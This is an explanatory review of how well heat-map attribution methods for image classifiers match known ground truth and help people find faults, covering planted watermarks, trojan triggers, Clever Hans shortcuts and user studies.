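It is unclear how much suppressors affect real heat maps. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found in simulations that many methods assign importance to suppressors, but says the effect in practice is hard to estimate and may vary a lot between fields. It recommends simulations with realistic data from the relevant field.

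Association with the label is also too weak a requirement on its own. A map of each pixel's correlation with the label in the training data would satisfy it, yet replacing all the network's weights with random numbers would not change that map.

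## How accurate are heat maps when the right answer is known?

Researchers measure a heat map's accuracy by comparing it with a reference region. Some design an experiment in which a network can succeed only by using a particular part of the image, such as a watermark, and treat that part as the ground truth. Others use regions that people have marked, such as the outline of an animal or an area of diseased lung.

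If a network must have used a watermark and the heat map leaves it out, the map has missed part of the explanation. A low score against a doctor's outline is harder to interpret, because the network may have relied on something outside the outline. A high score is also ambiguous, because a method may mark the tissue just by reproducing the photograph, as with the diseased leaves.

### A watermark the network has to use

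In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues imagine a network that learns to detect cancer in X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre. The cancer centre stamps the time on its images, so the timestamp predicts cancer. The network may have learned to use the timestamp, or it may have learned the medical signs and ignored the timestamp. In the second case, a map that leaves out the timestamp would be correct.

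Their solution is to make everything except the planted mark less useful. They keep each image's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then add the mark according to the new label. In a two-class task, a network that ignores the mark has an expected accuracy of at most $p^* = \max(r, 1-r)$. On $N$ test images, the probability that it still gets a share $p$ or more right by luck is at most

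$$\sum_{n=\lfloor pN\rfloor}^{N}\binom{N}{n}(p^*)^n(1-p^*)^{N-n}$$

With $r = 0.5$, 200 test images and 95 per cent correct answers, this is about $10^{-44}$. A network that does this well has almost certainly used the mark.

Zhou and colleagues applied the procedure to photographs of easily confused birds, such as two species of tern. The mark was a watermark, blur, a change of brightness, a shift in hue or pixel noise, always within a known region. They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks with $r = 0.5$ and marked only the images in the positive class. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. For these, they calculated the share of the heat map's total score that fell inside the region $F$ where the mark could appear:

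$$\text{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. The share should be close to 1 however small the region is. A random map would give a share equal to the fraction of the image that the region covers.

The gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP all failed to consistently place nearly all of their attribution in the region that contained information about the label. SHAP did best, placing 69 per cent there on average when the region covered 40 per cent of the image. That beats the 40 per cent expected from a random map, but nearly a third of the attribution still fell on pixels that contained no information about the label.

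This is a strict measure. If a watermark covers 5 per cent of the image, and its pixels score 10 while all the others score 1, the watermark would be obvious to a viewer but would receive only 34 per cent of the total score. Some of the score outside the region may also be faithful, because a network's output can respond to uninformative pixels without the predicted class changing, as in BlockMNIST.

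Another of their experiments is less open to this objection because it compares the same network at different stages of training. As accuracy rises, the network must be relying more on the mark, so the mark's share of the score should rise too. That share rose clearly only for SHAP on watermarks. For the other methods and marks, the trend was weak or noisy. SHAP was also better at finding large watermarks than small ones, although people need the most help with marks they would otherwise overlook.

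The methods often did better when the evidence was a watermark than when it was the absence of one. An image without a watermark belongs to the negative class, so the blank corner explains the prediction, but it has little for a map to highlight. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every place where a watermark could have appeared as possible evidence. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a network may predict "negative" because the top is blank. A test that accepted only the bottom watermark would reject a map that correctly highlighted the top.

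When $r$ is above 0.5, the bird also predicts the label, and there is no longer a single correct way to divide the score. Zhou and colleagues use the Shapley value as a reference, which averages what the marked region $M$ adds with and without the rest of the image $O$. If $a(\cdot)$ is the network's accuracy with only the listed parts available, then

$$v(M) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(M) - a(\varnothing) + a(M\cup O) - a(O)\big]$$

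For a nearly perfect network, $a(M)$ and $a(M \cup O)$ are 1, $a(\varnothing)$ is 0.5 and $a(O)$ is at most $r$, so $v(M)$ is at least $(1.5 - r)/2$. The two parts' values add up to 0.5, so the mark's share is at least $1.5 - r$. With $r = 0.8$, the mark should get at least 70 per cent of the score.

In another 120 networks, SHAP's score for watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as expected. The gradient's score for watermarks followed the predicted range only on images that contained a watermark. Scores for the other marks showed no such trend, even with SHAP, which is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

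### Comparing networks and cutting connections

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects from ten classes into scenes from ten classes, making 100,000 images. A network that names the object should depend on the object more than a network that names the scene does, so its map of the same picture should give the object a higher score. This test doesn't require knowing exactly what score the object should get. Yang and Kim found that some methods were more likely than others to overstate a feature's importance.

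Zhou and colleagues object to the assumption in Yang and Kim's benchmark that an object correlated with the scene label should get a high score from a scene classifier. If the scene alone predicts the label perfectly, the network can ignore the object. Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem in a dataset of dogs and birds published by Adebayo and colleagues in 2020, whose creators expected maps to focus only on the background because it always matched the label. A network trained on this dataset could reach high accuracy from the animal alone, the background alone, or both, so a perfect correlation in the data does not establish what a network uses.

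A network's connections can provide firmer evidence, because they determine which parts of an image can affect a logit. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) arranged photographs in a grid and disconnected the cells from one another, fully in their DiFull test and partially in their DiPart test. In DiFull, the logit being explained is connected to only one cell, so any score in the other cells is an error. In DiPart, the network's convolutions can still reach slightly across the cell borders. The two tests gave very similar results on VGG11 and ResNet18. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) reports the same for VGG19 and ResNet152.

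The gradient can't fail the DiFull test, because the derivative for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Grad-CAM can fail, and its formula shows why. Suppose there is one feature map with two positions, of which only the first is connected to the logit:

| | Connected position | Disconnected position |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 5 |
| Gradient of the logit | 0.6 | 0 |
| Activation times average gradient, 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

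Both positions get the same average gradient, so the disconnected one has the higher score, even though nothing there can affect the logit. The test doesn't measure whether a method marks the right details within the connected photograph, so the gradient's success is weak evidence of its accuracy there.

### Questions and artificial birds

Synthetic images give researchers more control over where the evidence is. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), Arras, Osman and Samek tested ten heat-map methods on networks that answer questions about such images. A network needs information from the sphere to answer "What colour is the small sphere?", so the map should highlight the sphere. Some of the study's conclusions contradicted those of earlier comparisons.

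One of their measures, relevance rank accuracy, is the share of the map's $K$ highest-scoring pixels that fall inside the correct region, where $K$ is the number of pixels in that region. If the region has 500 pixels and 350 of the map's top 500 fall inside it, the map scores 0.7. A faithful map might still score below 1, because a network's answer may also depend on pixels showing that other objects aren't small spheres.

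*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses computer-drawn birds from 50 invented species, with 50,000 training images and 500 test images. Every complete bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. Researchers can redraw a bird without its beak and measure how the trained network's output changes. This avoids the unnatural grey patch of an ordinary occlusion test, and removing a part never turns the bird into a different valid species. The measured change serves as the correct answer, so researchers don't have to assume in advance which part the network uses.

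Such images are far simpler than most real photographs. *AttributionLab* (2023) acknowledges that its fully synthetic settings may look primitive and presents them as a laboratory check before deployment. Such a check can show that a method wrongly gives importance to irrelevant features, but a method that passes may still fail on a more complex network.

### A hidden trigger as the known cause

One can also plant a known cause in an ordinary ImageNet network. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, implanted trojans, which are hidden rules that make a network give a chosen wrong answer when it sees a certain trigger. They used four small pictures as patch triggers:

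| Patch | Images affected | Wrong answer | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Any | Bullfrog | 95.8 |
| Clownfish | Any | Albatross | 93.3 |
| Green star | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0 |
| Strawberry | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0 |

To implant a patch trojan, the researchers added the patch to one in every 3,000 training images and trained the network for two more passes through the data. The patch measured 64 by 64 pixels in an image of 224 by 224. They placed it at random, varied its colours and blurred its border so that the network wouldn't just learn to recognise a sharp edge. The study implanted 12 trojans in total, four of them patches, and the network's accuracy on ordinary images was 2.9 percentage points lower afterwards.

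Casper and colleagues then made heat maps for 100 images containing a patch, using 16 attribution methods on a ResNet50 and a VGG19. They calculated the pixel-by-pixel correlation between each map and a mask of the patch, and did the same for an edge detector. Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. The gradient, LIME and three other methods that alter the input beat it modestly on average. Casper and colleagues report no such advantage for Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation or relevance propagation.

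These results are damaging because the trigger is known to cause the wrong answer in nearly every image. But the correlation also depends on how much of the square patch the map marks. The patch covers about 8 per cent of the image. If a network recognised the smiley from its eyes and mouth, and a map marked only those pixels, which make up a tenth of the patch, the correlation would be about 0.30. A map that marked half the patch and nothing else would have a correlation of 0.69.

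The measure also allowed negative scores. A map with equally strong positive and negative speckle inside the patch, and zeros elsewhere, would have a correlation of zero even though it marks exactly the right place. Occlusion has an advantage here because it covers blocks of pixels, so it produces blocky maps. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion can struggle with small features, large features and combinations of features, so its success with one medium-sized patch doesn't make it the best method for every fault.

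### Regions marked by doctors

Medical images provide a more realistic test, but nobody knows for certain what the network used. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared heat maps with masks in three datasets. Clinicians had outlined infected areas in chest X-rays in a COVID-19 dataset, and air around a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in another. The third had outlines of cats and dogs. The study covered 11 networks and five attribution methods, with three training runs per network and 200 test images per run.

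They used the relevance rank accuracy from CLEVR-XAI. A random map's expected score equals the fraction of the image that the mask covers, which differs greatly between the datasets. The table shows this chance level alongside the results for one of the networks, DenseNet-169.

| Method | COVID-19 | Pets | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature permutation | 0.377 | 0.324 | 0.014 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.024 |
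| Gradient | 0.296 | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.226 | 0.355 | 0.032 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.223 | 0.354 | 0.031 |
| Expected from a random map | 0.181 | 0.297 | 0.014 |

Feature permutation swaps patches between images and measures how the network's output changes. It was the best method on the COVID-19 dataset and the worst on the other two, although the type of network was the same. GradientSHAP, a relative of Integrated Gradients that uses random baselines, always performed close to chance.

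The pneumothorax scores are close to zero, and Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may rely on cues outside the marked areas. This is plausible, since a network could recognise a treated patient by the tube that drains the air. But the average mask covers only 1.4 per cent of the image, so a map that is off by a few pixels can miss it entirely. The gradient's 0.033 is also more than twice the chance level. DenseNet-169 did fairly well at the task, with an AUC of 0.86 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The experiment can't show whether it used the wrong cues or the maps failed to show the right ones.

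Cedro and Chlebus also propose a measure called Dual-Polarity Precision, which averages the share of positive score that falls inside the mask and the share of negative score that falls outside it. Their baseline of 0 for methods without negative scores is too low. A uniform positive map puts 29.7 per cent of its score inside the average pet mask, so its Dual-Polarity Precision would be half of that, or 0.149. Grad-CAM's results on the pet images were between 0.155 and 0.225. Cedro and Chlebus conclude that Grad-CAM is clearly above their baseline, but some of its results were barely better than chance.

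### Larger networks

Larger networks usually did not give better maps in a study by Cedro and Chlebus, although developers might expect them to learn more meaningful features. The study compared networks of different sizes within the ResNet, DenseNet and vision transformer families, from 6.9 million to 302.8 million parameters overall. The largest network in its family was best in 11 of 90 statistical tests. Smaller networks did as well or better in 31, and there was no significant difference in the other 48. Most of the differences were negligible or small.

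Pretraining on a large collection of images didn't reliably help either. Pretrained networks did better in 15 of 60 tests, networks trained from scratch did as well or better in 15, and there was no significant difference in the other 30.

Pretraining did affect the parameter-randomisation test. Cedro and Chlebus randomised ten layers of a ResNet-50 and measured the change in the map as one minus the absolute correlation with the original. For the gradient, the change was 0.848 in a network trained from scratch and 0.998 in a pretrained one. They interpret the larger change as stronger dependence on the learned weights, but Binder and colleagues' criticism implies that noisier maps could also produce it. Maps that changed more when the weights were randomised didn't consistently agree better with the masks.

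### The same methods on eight networks

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested whether a method that is good for one kind of network is also good for another. They applied 13 methods to one convolutional network (ResNet-50) and seven newer networks that use various forms of attention. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs with exact outlines of the objects.

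They first used the Pointing Game with a rectangle around each object. Grad-CAM's highest point fell inside the rectangle for 98 per cent of images on ResNet-50 and for nearly all on Swin-B, a transformer that computes attention within small windows. But the rectangles were large and usually central, so even a random point fell inside 61 per cent of the time.

Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured what share of the map's total score fell within the object's exact outline. The table gives this share for six methods on five of the networks. For a random map, the share would be 0.18. VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image.

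| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B1 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

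Grad-CAM's nearly perfect result on Swin-B drops to 0.51 because its highest point is on the object but about half of its score is elsewhere. The highest share on the object for any method and network was 0.60. The rectangles made the maps look much better than this measure does, though a low share doesn't prove that a map is wrong, since a network may use the background.

The ranking of the methods also depends on the network. Using the rectangles, Nishankar and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.35 between networks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They conclude that rankings from convolutional networks don't reliably hold for transformers.

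Ranking the six methods by their published scores on the exact outlines gives a rank correlation with ResNet-50 of 0.82 for ViT-B/16, 0.88 for Swin-B, and between 0.82 and 0.97 for the three networks not in the table. For the two versions of EfficientViT, it is −0.13 and −0.09. Most of the change in ranking therefore comes from EfficientViT, which uses linear attention, a substitute for the usual attention calculation that needs less computation. The rectangles may have exaggerated the changes for the other networks, because eight of the 11 methods tested on ResNet-50 scored at least 0.92 and tiny differences determined their order. However, the correlations for the exact outlines are rough because they are based on only six methods.

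Nishankar and colleagues suggest that linear attention spreads information from the whole image to every position, giving Grad-CAM a flatter feature map. Across 20 images, the relative variation between positions was 0.29 for EfficientViT and 0.56 for Swin-B. This can't be the whole explanation, because Grad-CAM does comparatively well on ViT-B/16, where every patch also exchanges information with every other. The networks also differ in size.

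Two other measures from the same study show how a single score can mislead. Attention rollout gave the most stable maps on ViT-B/16 when the image changed slightly, but its highest point fell inside the rectangle for only 64 per cent of images, barely above chance. A common test of faithfulness changes random sets of pixels and checks whether the output changes most when those pixels have high scores. This test could not distinguish between the methods. Its average results lay between −0.072 and 0.085, while results for single images typically varied by more than 0.2. Each set contained only 224 pixels, less than half a per cent of the image, so the changes in output may have been too small to be informative.

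### Choosing a method for a particular network

Methods that alter the input did best in both tests where the network had to respond to a planted cue. SHAP came first in the test by Zhou and colleagues, and occlusion came first in the test by Casper and colleagues. Feature permutation also alters the input, but it ranked first on COVID-19 images and last on pets. Grad-CAM found objects well in most of the networks that Nishankar and colleagues tested, but it scored close to chance on EfficientViT-B2. The Pointing Game, which uses generous rectangles, was the only one of these comparisons in which any method came close to a perfect score.

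Developers therefore need to test a method themselves rather than just choose the one that scored best on a published benchmark. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining the real network, developers train a similar one that is guaranteed to use a known feature and check whether the method highlights it. That feature should resemble the fault they are worried about, since a method that finds a large watermark may still miss a slight change in brightness.

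## Can people find a model's failures with heat maps?

Researchers have used heat maps to find real faults in image classifiers, including one that had gone unnoticed in a popular benchmark for almost a decade. But in controlled experiments, people who didn't know what to look for rarely rejected a faulty model. In the successful cases, researchers also edited the images and checked whether the model's answer changed.

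### The photographer's tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs. A Fisher vector classifier is an older kind of model that summarises small patches of an image as one long list of numbers and feeds the list to a linear classifier. The two models were almost equally good at recognising horses. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks photographs with horses above those without, was 81.6 per cent for the neural network and 80.5 per cent for the Fisher vector classifier.

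Relevance propagation produced very different heat maps for the neural network and the Fisher vector classifier. For a photograph of a horse and rider, the network's map marked the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's map marked the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About one in five of the horse photographs had such a tag, and the classifier had learned to treat it as a sign of a horse.

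Researchers call this a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' facial expressions and couldn't answer when he didn't see a face.

A map that marks a tag is weak evidence by itself, because some methods mark any sharp edge. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore edited the photographs:

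| Photograph | Does the Fisher vector classifier detect a horse? |
|---|---|
| Horse, with the tag | Yes |
| Same photograph, tag removed | No |
| Sports car on a meadow, no tag | No |
| Same photograph, tag added | Yes |

The neural network's output for the horse barely changed when the researchers removed the tag. These edits would have shown the Fisher vector classifier's dependence on the tag even without a heat map. The map was useful because it gave the researchers a reason to edit the tag rather than one of the many other details in the photographs.

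### Sorting maps by the hundred

Few people have time to inspect a map for every photograph, and they can easily miss a habit that affects only some of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the search with a procedure they call spectral relevance analysis. It makes a heat map for every photograph of a class, shrinks each map to a coarse grid, and links each map to the ones most like it. Let $W$ be the table of link strengths between maps, and $D$ a diagonal matrix with the total link strength of each map. The procedure then computes the eigenvalues of

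$$L = D - W$$

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. Suppose maps A and B mark the tag, and C and D mark the horse. If the only links are between A and B and between C and D, each of strength 1, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. Adding a weak link of 0.1 between B and C changes them to 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. Only one is now exactly zero, but the jump from 0.095 to 2 still indicates two groups. Real maps seldom form fully separate groups, so the procedure uses such jumps to estimate the number of groups.

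The analysis found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse photographs. In one group, the maps marked the horse and rider. In two others, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones, they marked the tag. In the fourth, they marked hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding.

The procedure also found a fault in the neural network. The network needed square images, so its developers had padded the photographs by repeating the border pixels. For aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue bands above and below the picture, and one group of "aeroplane" maps marked those bands. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the fault.

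They confirmed the finding by changing the padding. Every alternative they tried lowered the average "aeroplane" score of aeroplane photographs. Random noise lowered it most, and sky-blue bands lowered it less than cropping or randomly coloured bands did. Plain bands of a suitable colour raised the score of photographs without aeroplanes. The network still recognised aeroplanes mainly by the aeroplane itself, but plain borders helped.

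The network's maps came from the $\alpha\beta$ rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. Sixt and colleagues later found that this setting loses most of the information from the upper layers of the networks they tested. The discovery that the maps led to is still sound because the padding experiments support it.

Clustering works best for a cue that appears in the same place across images, because it compares where the maps are bright. A tag that appears in a different spot in each photograph might not form a group. A group doesn't necessarily reveal a fault, so someone still has to decide whether hurdles are an acceptable reason for the model to answer "horse".

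### Four planted bugs

The horse and aeroplane cases are successes that researchers chose to report, so they don't show how often heat maps miss a fault. To find out, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted four bugs and tested which ones the maps revealed (*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, 2020).

For the first bug, the researchers put every bird in the training data on a sky background and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network could tell sky from bamboo with 97 per cent accuracy in pictures without an animal, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds. For 13 of the 15 attribution methods, the maps had an SSIM of 0.44 to 0.70 with a mask of the background. The other two methods scored below 0.08. All 15 scored higher against a second reference, from 0.78 to 0.98, but the researchers built that reference partly from a map of the background alone, so some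 agreement was automatic.

For the second bug, they flipped the labels of 10 per cent of the training images. They then compared maps of the same image from two networks, one trained with the image's correct label and the other with its wrong label. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99, so the maps gave little sign of the error. However, the methods may not have failed. The second network's training accuracy was 93.2 per cent. If that figure counts the flipped labels as correct, the network may have failed to learn as many as two thirds of them. It would still have given the true answer for those images, so the maps should be similar.

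The third bug was a network whose upper layers had lost their learned weights. Guided backpropagation and several relevance propagation rules failed to reveal it, as in the earlier randomisation tests. The fourth was an input unlike the training data. A network trained on clothing and one trained on handwritten digits produced similar-looking gradient maps for a picture of clothing. A viewer would see the garment in both maps, which had an SSIM of 0.70, although their rank correlation was almost zero.

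Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions and one of three kinds of heat map. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bug | 4 | 4 | 3 |
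| Spurious background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

These are median ratings. Participants also rejected the model with a random top layer and the one given unfamiliar breeds. For those bugs and the wrong labels, they mostly judged the model by its visibly wrong predictions rather than the maps.

The spurious background is the most informative case, because a model with this bug can give correct answers for a bad reason. Most participants noticed that the maps didn't highlight what they expected, and with two of the three methods the median rating fell from 4 to 2. Some people still recommended the model, so the maps seem to have raised doubts without settling them. Since every participant saw maps, the study can't show how people would have rated the models from predictions alone. People also know what dogs look like, and Adebayo and colleagues are unsure whether users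 would rely on predictions as much in a task they know nothing about.

### When nobody knows what to look for

A developer who already suspects that a model relies on the background can look for this in the maps. It is harder to find a cue nobody has thought of. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays. The paper also cites a real case, a hip fracture detector that relied on the type of scanner. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reports that COVID-19 detectors relied on shortcuts too.

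Adebayo and colleagues planted a tag, a pattern of stripes or a background blur in one class of three datasets: hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To make sure that a model depended on the cue, they added it to images that the model had not assigned to that class, $j$, and counted how many changed:

$$\text{spurious score} = \Pr(\text{answer with cue} = j \mid \text{answer without cue} \neq j)$$

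They counted a model as faulty if the score was above 0.85 and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class. They then measured SSIM between heat maps, and between heat maps and a reference that marks only the cue. These are the results for the tag:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hand X-rays** | | | | |
| Faulty model's map and the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
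| Normal model's map and the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and normal model, image without tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| **Dogs** | | | | |
| Faulty model's map and the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Normal model's map and the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Faulty and normal model, image without tag | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

When the tag was in the image, the faulty model's maps matched it fairly well, but so did the normal model's maps, although that model ignored the tag. For gradient maps of dog images, the normal model's maps matched slightly better. SSIM itself may explain part of this, since the reference is blank nearly everywhere and a mostly dark map will agree with it there. Still, a developer who saw the tag highlighted could easily have blamed the normal model. The blur was harder to detect than the tag with every method.

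The third comparison represents a developer who only has images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't expose the fault in this situation, because maps from the two models are too similar. Their results support this for guided backpropagation but not for the other methods, whose values of 0.35 to 0.42 are weak similarity by the paper's own standard. This weak similarity doesn't show that the maps would have helped, though. Woerl and colleagues found that gradient maps differ greatly even between equally good networks, so the comparison needs a baseline of two normal models. A developer with only one model also has no second set of maps to compare.

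An exercise in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) suggests that heat maps of images without the cue can sometimes reveal that a model relies on it. The exercise adds a marker to the corner of one class's training images. The trained model correctly classifies 98 per cent of marked test images but only 63 per cent of unmarked ones. The table shows the share of maps whose highest point falls in that corner.

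| Test images | Gradient map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| With the marker | 96% | 100% |
| Without the marker | 56% | 92% |

Heat maps for a model trained without the marker rarely peaked in that corner. Someone who repeatedly saw highlights on the empty corner would therefore have reason to ask what had been there in the training images. But this marker was always in the same position, and a cue that moved around would not produce repeated highlights in one place.

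*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also argues that some explanations may detect unknown cues. It proposes a score that works for all types of explanation, whereas Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM for heat maps and other statistics for other types.

Adebayo and colleagues added a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible spurious cues. Besides SmoothGrad, they tested TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defines, and a method that ranks training images by their influence. The table shows the median recommendation on the same scale from 1 to 5.

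| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who were given no explanation recommended the faulty model. SmoothGrad lowered the median rating to the middle of the scale, which isn't a rejection. Only people who knew about possible cues and used TCAV rejected the model. TCAV has an advantage here because someone must name the tag as a concept before the method can test it.

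### Comparing a suspect with normal networks

Human judgement could be the weak link, so Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, replaced it with a measurement. They used 12 normal ResNet-50 networks, which differed only in their random seed, and 24 anomalous ones. If $z$ is the suspect network's map of an image and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the normal networks' maps, the anomaly score is

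$$A = \frac{\text{average of } d(z, z_i)}{\text{average of } d(z_i, z_j) \text{ over pairs of normal networks}}$$

The distance $d$ approximates how different two pictures look to a person. A score near 1 means the suspect network's map differs from the normal maps about as much as the normal maps differ from one another. A method detects a network if the network's average score over 50 ordinary images is higher than every normal network's.

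Every method detected nearly all of the networks whose training had changed drastically. Most of those networks had also lost accuracy, so a developer would have noticed the problem without a map. The table shows how many of the subtler anomalies each method detected.

| Anomaly | Networks | Guided backpropagation | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trigger | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
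| Class number printed on training images | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| One class missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces blurred in training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Denain and Steinhardt then tested whether the maps could pick out the images on which a network behaved abnormally. They mixed 40 normal images with 40 problem images and calculated the probability that a random problem image had a higher anomaly score than a random normal one, where 0.5 is chance. For hidden triggers, the four attribution methods reached 0.94 to 1.00. Integrated Gradients had detected only one of these six networks from ordinary images, so its maps revealed much more when the images contained the trigger. The networks' predictions would also have revealed the problem, since they were wrong on almost every image with the trigger.

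For the printed class numbers, Integrated Gradients scored 0.77 to 0.85 when up to half of the training images had them, but 0.42 when all did. Denain and Steinhardt find this drop surprising. It may be because a network trained only on numbered images also behaves strangely on images without a number, so images with and without numbers both get high anomaly scores.

They conclude that attribution methods are close to chance for most anomalies. Their figures are somewhat better than that. Of the 56 results for the four methods, 15 lie between 0.40 and 0.60, or 15 of 32 without the hidden triggers. But they designed the tests to be easier than real debugging, because real developers don't have a dozen near-identical normal networks and nobody gives them the problem images.

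### Can people predict what the model will do?

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its mistakes. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 64 people who had a technical background. Participants predicted whether a VGG16 network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. They could study 12 similar photographs with the network's answers, and half of them also saw heat maps of those examples.

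People with maps were right 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.1 per cent for people without maps and 50 per cent for guessing. The difference between the two groups is barely significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct answer per 14 photographs.

The paper gives two sets of figures for how often participants correctly predicted the network's mistakes. The results section gives 46.9 per cent for false alarms and 36.7 per cent for missed animals, while the conclusion gives 49.2 and 43.8 per cent. The two sets are consistent if the second covers only people who saw maps. If the groups were the same size, people without maps would then have scored about 45 and 30 per cent, and almost all the benefit of the maps would have come from photographs that the network got wrong. That would be encouraging, although even with maps people did no better than guessing on those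 photographs. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design doesn't support firm conclusions about separate types of mistake.

The maps also changed what people paid attention to. Among participants who saw maps, 83.9 per cent of the features they thought the network used were things a map can highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 54.6 per cent among those without maps. Participants with maps mentioned background and colour less often. If a model's fault is its response to contrast or blur, heat maps may make people less likely to notice it.

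These maps came from the same doubtful relevance propagation setting as those in the aeroplane case, so a better method might have helped people more.

Adebayo and colleagues report that a large study by Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found that heat maps helped users no more than the most similar training images did. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) cites a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased model.

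Some user studies don't test whether people can find a model's failures. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether gradient maps gave enough information and made them trust the classification. High ratings would show that people find the maps plausible. If the model relied on a photographer's tag, a map that increased people's trust in the classification would do harm.

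### A procedure, applied to the horse classifier

Heat maps are most useful for deciding what to test. A developer with the horse classifier should first check the attribution method on that model. One check is to make maps for "horse" and "car" from the same tagged photograph. If the tag is equally bright in both, the map gives no reason to link it to horses. Another is to replace the learned weights with random ones, which should make the tag stand out less. The map should also differ from the output of an edge detector, which will mark the tag's letters along with the horse, the rider and the fence.

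Zhou and colleagues also recommend first trying heat maps on a model with a known cue. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) used such a model to choose a debugging method and found SG-IG-SQ, a variant of Integrated Gradients, more promising than the original.

The next step is to look at many maps. If one in five horse photographs has a tag, five chosen at random will all lack it about a third of the time, since $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. With 20 photographs, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. If a cue appears in only one photograph in a hundred, even a random sample of 100 will not include it 37 per cent of the time, so sorting the maps of the whole dataset is safer.

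Once the tag looks suspicious, the developer should write down a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "adding this tag to a photograph without a horse makes the classifier predict 'horse'". Doing so before the test makes a negative result harder to explain away.

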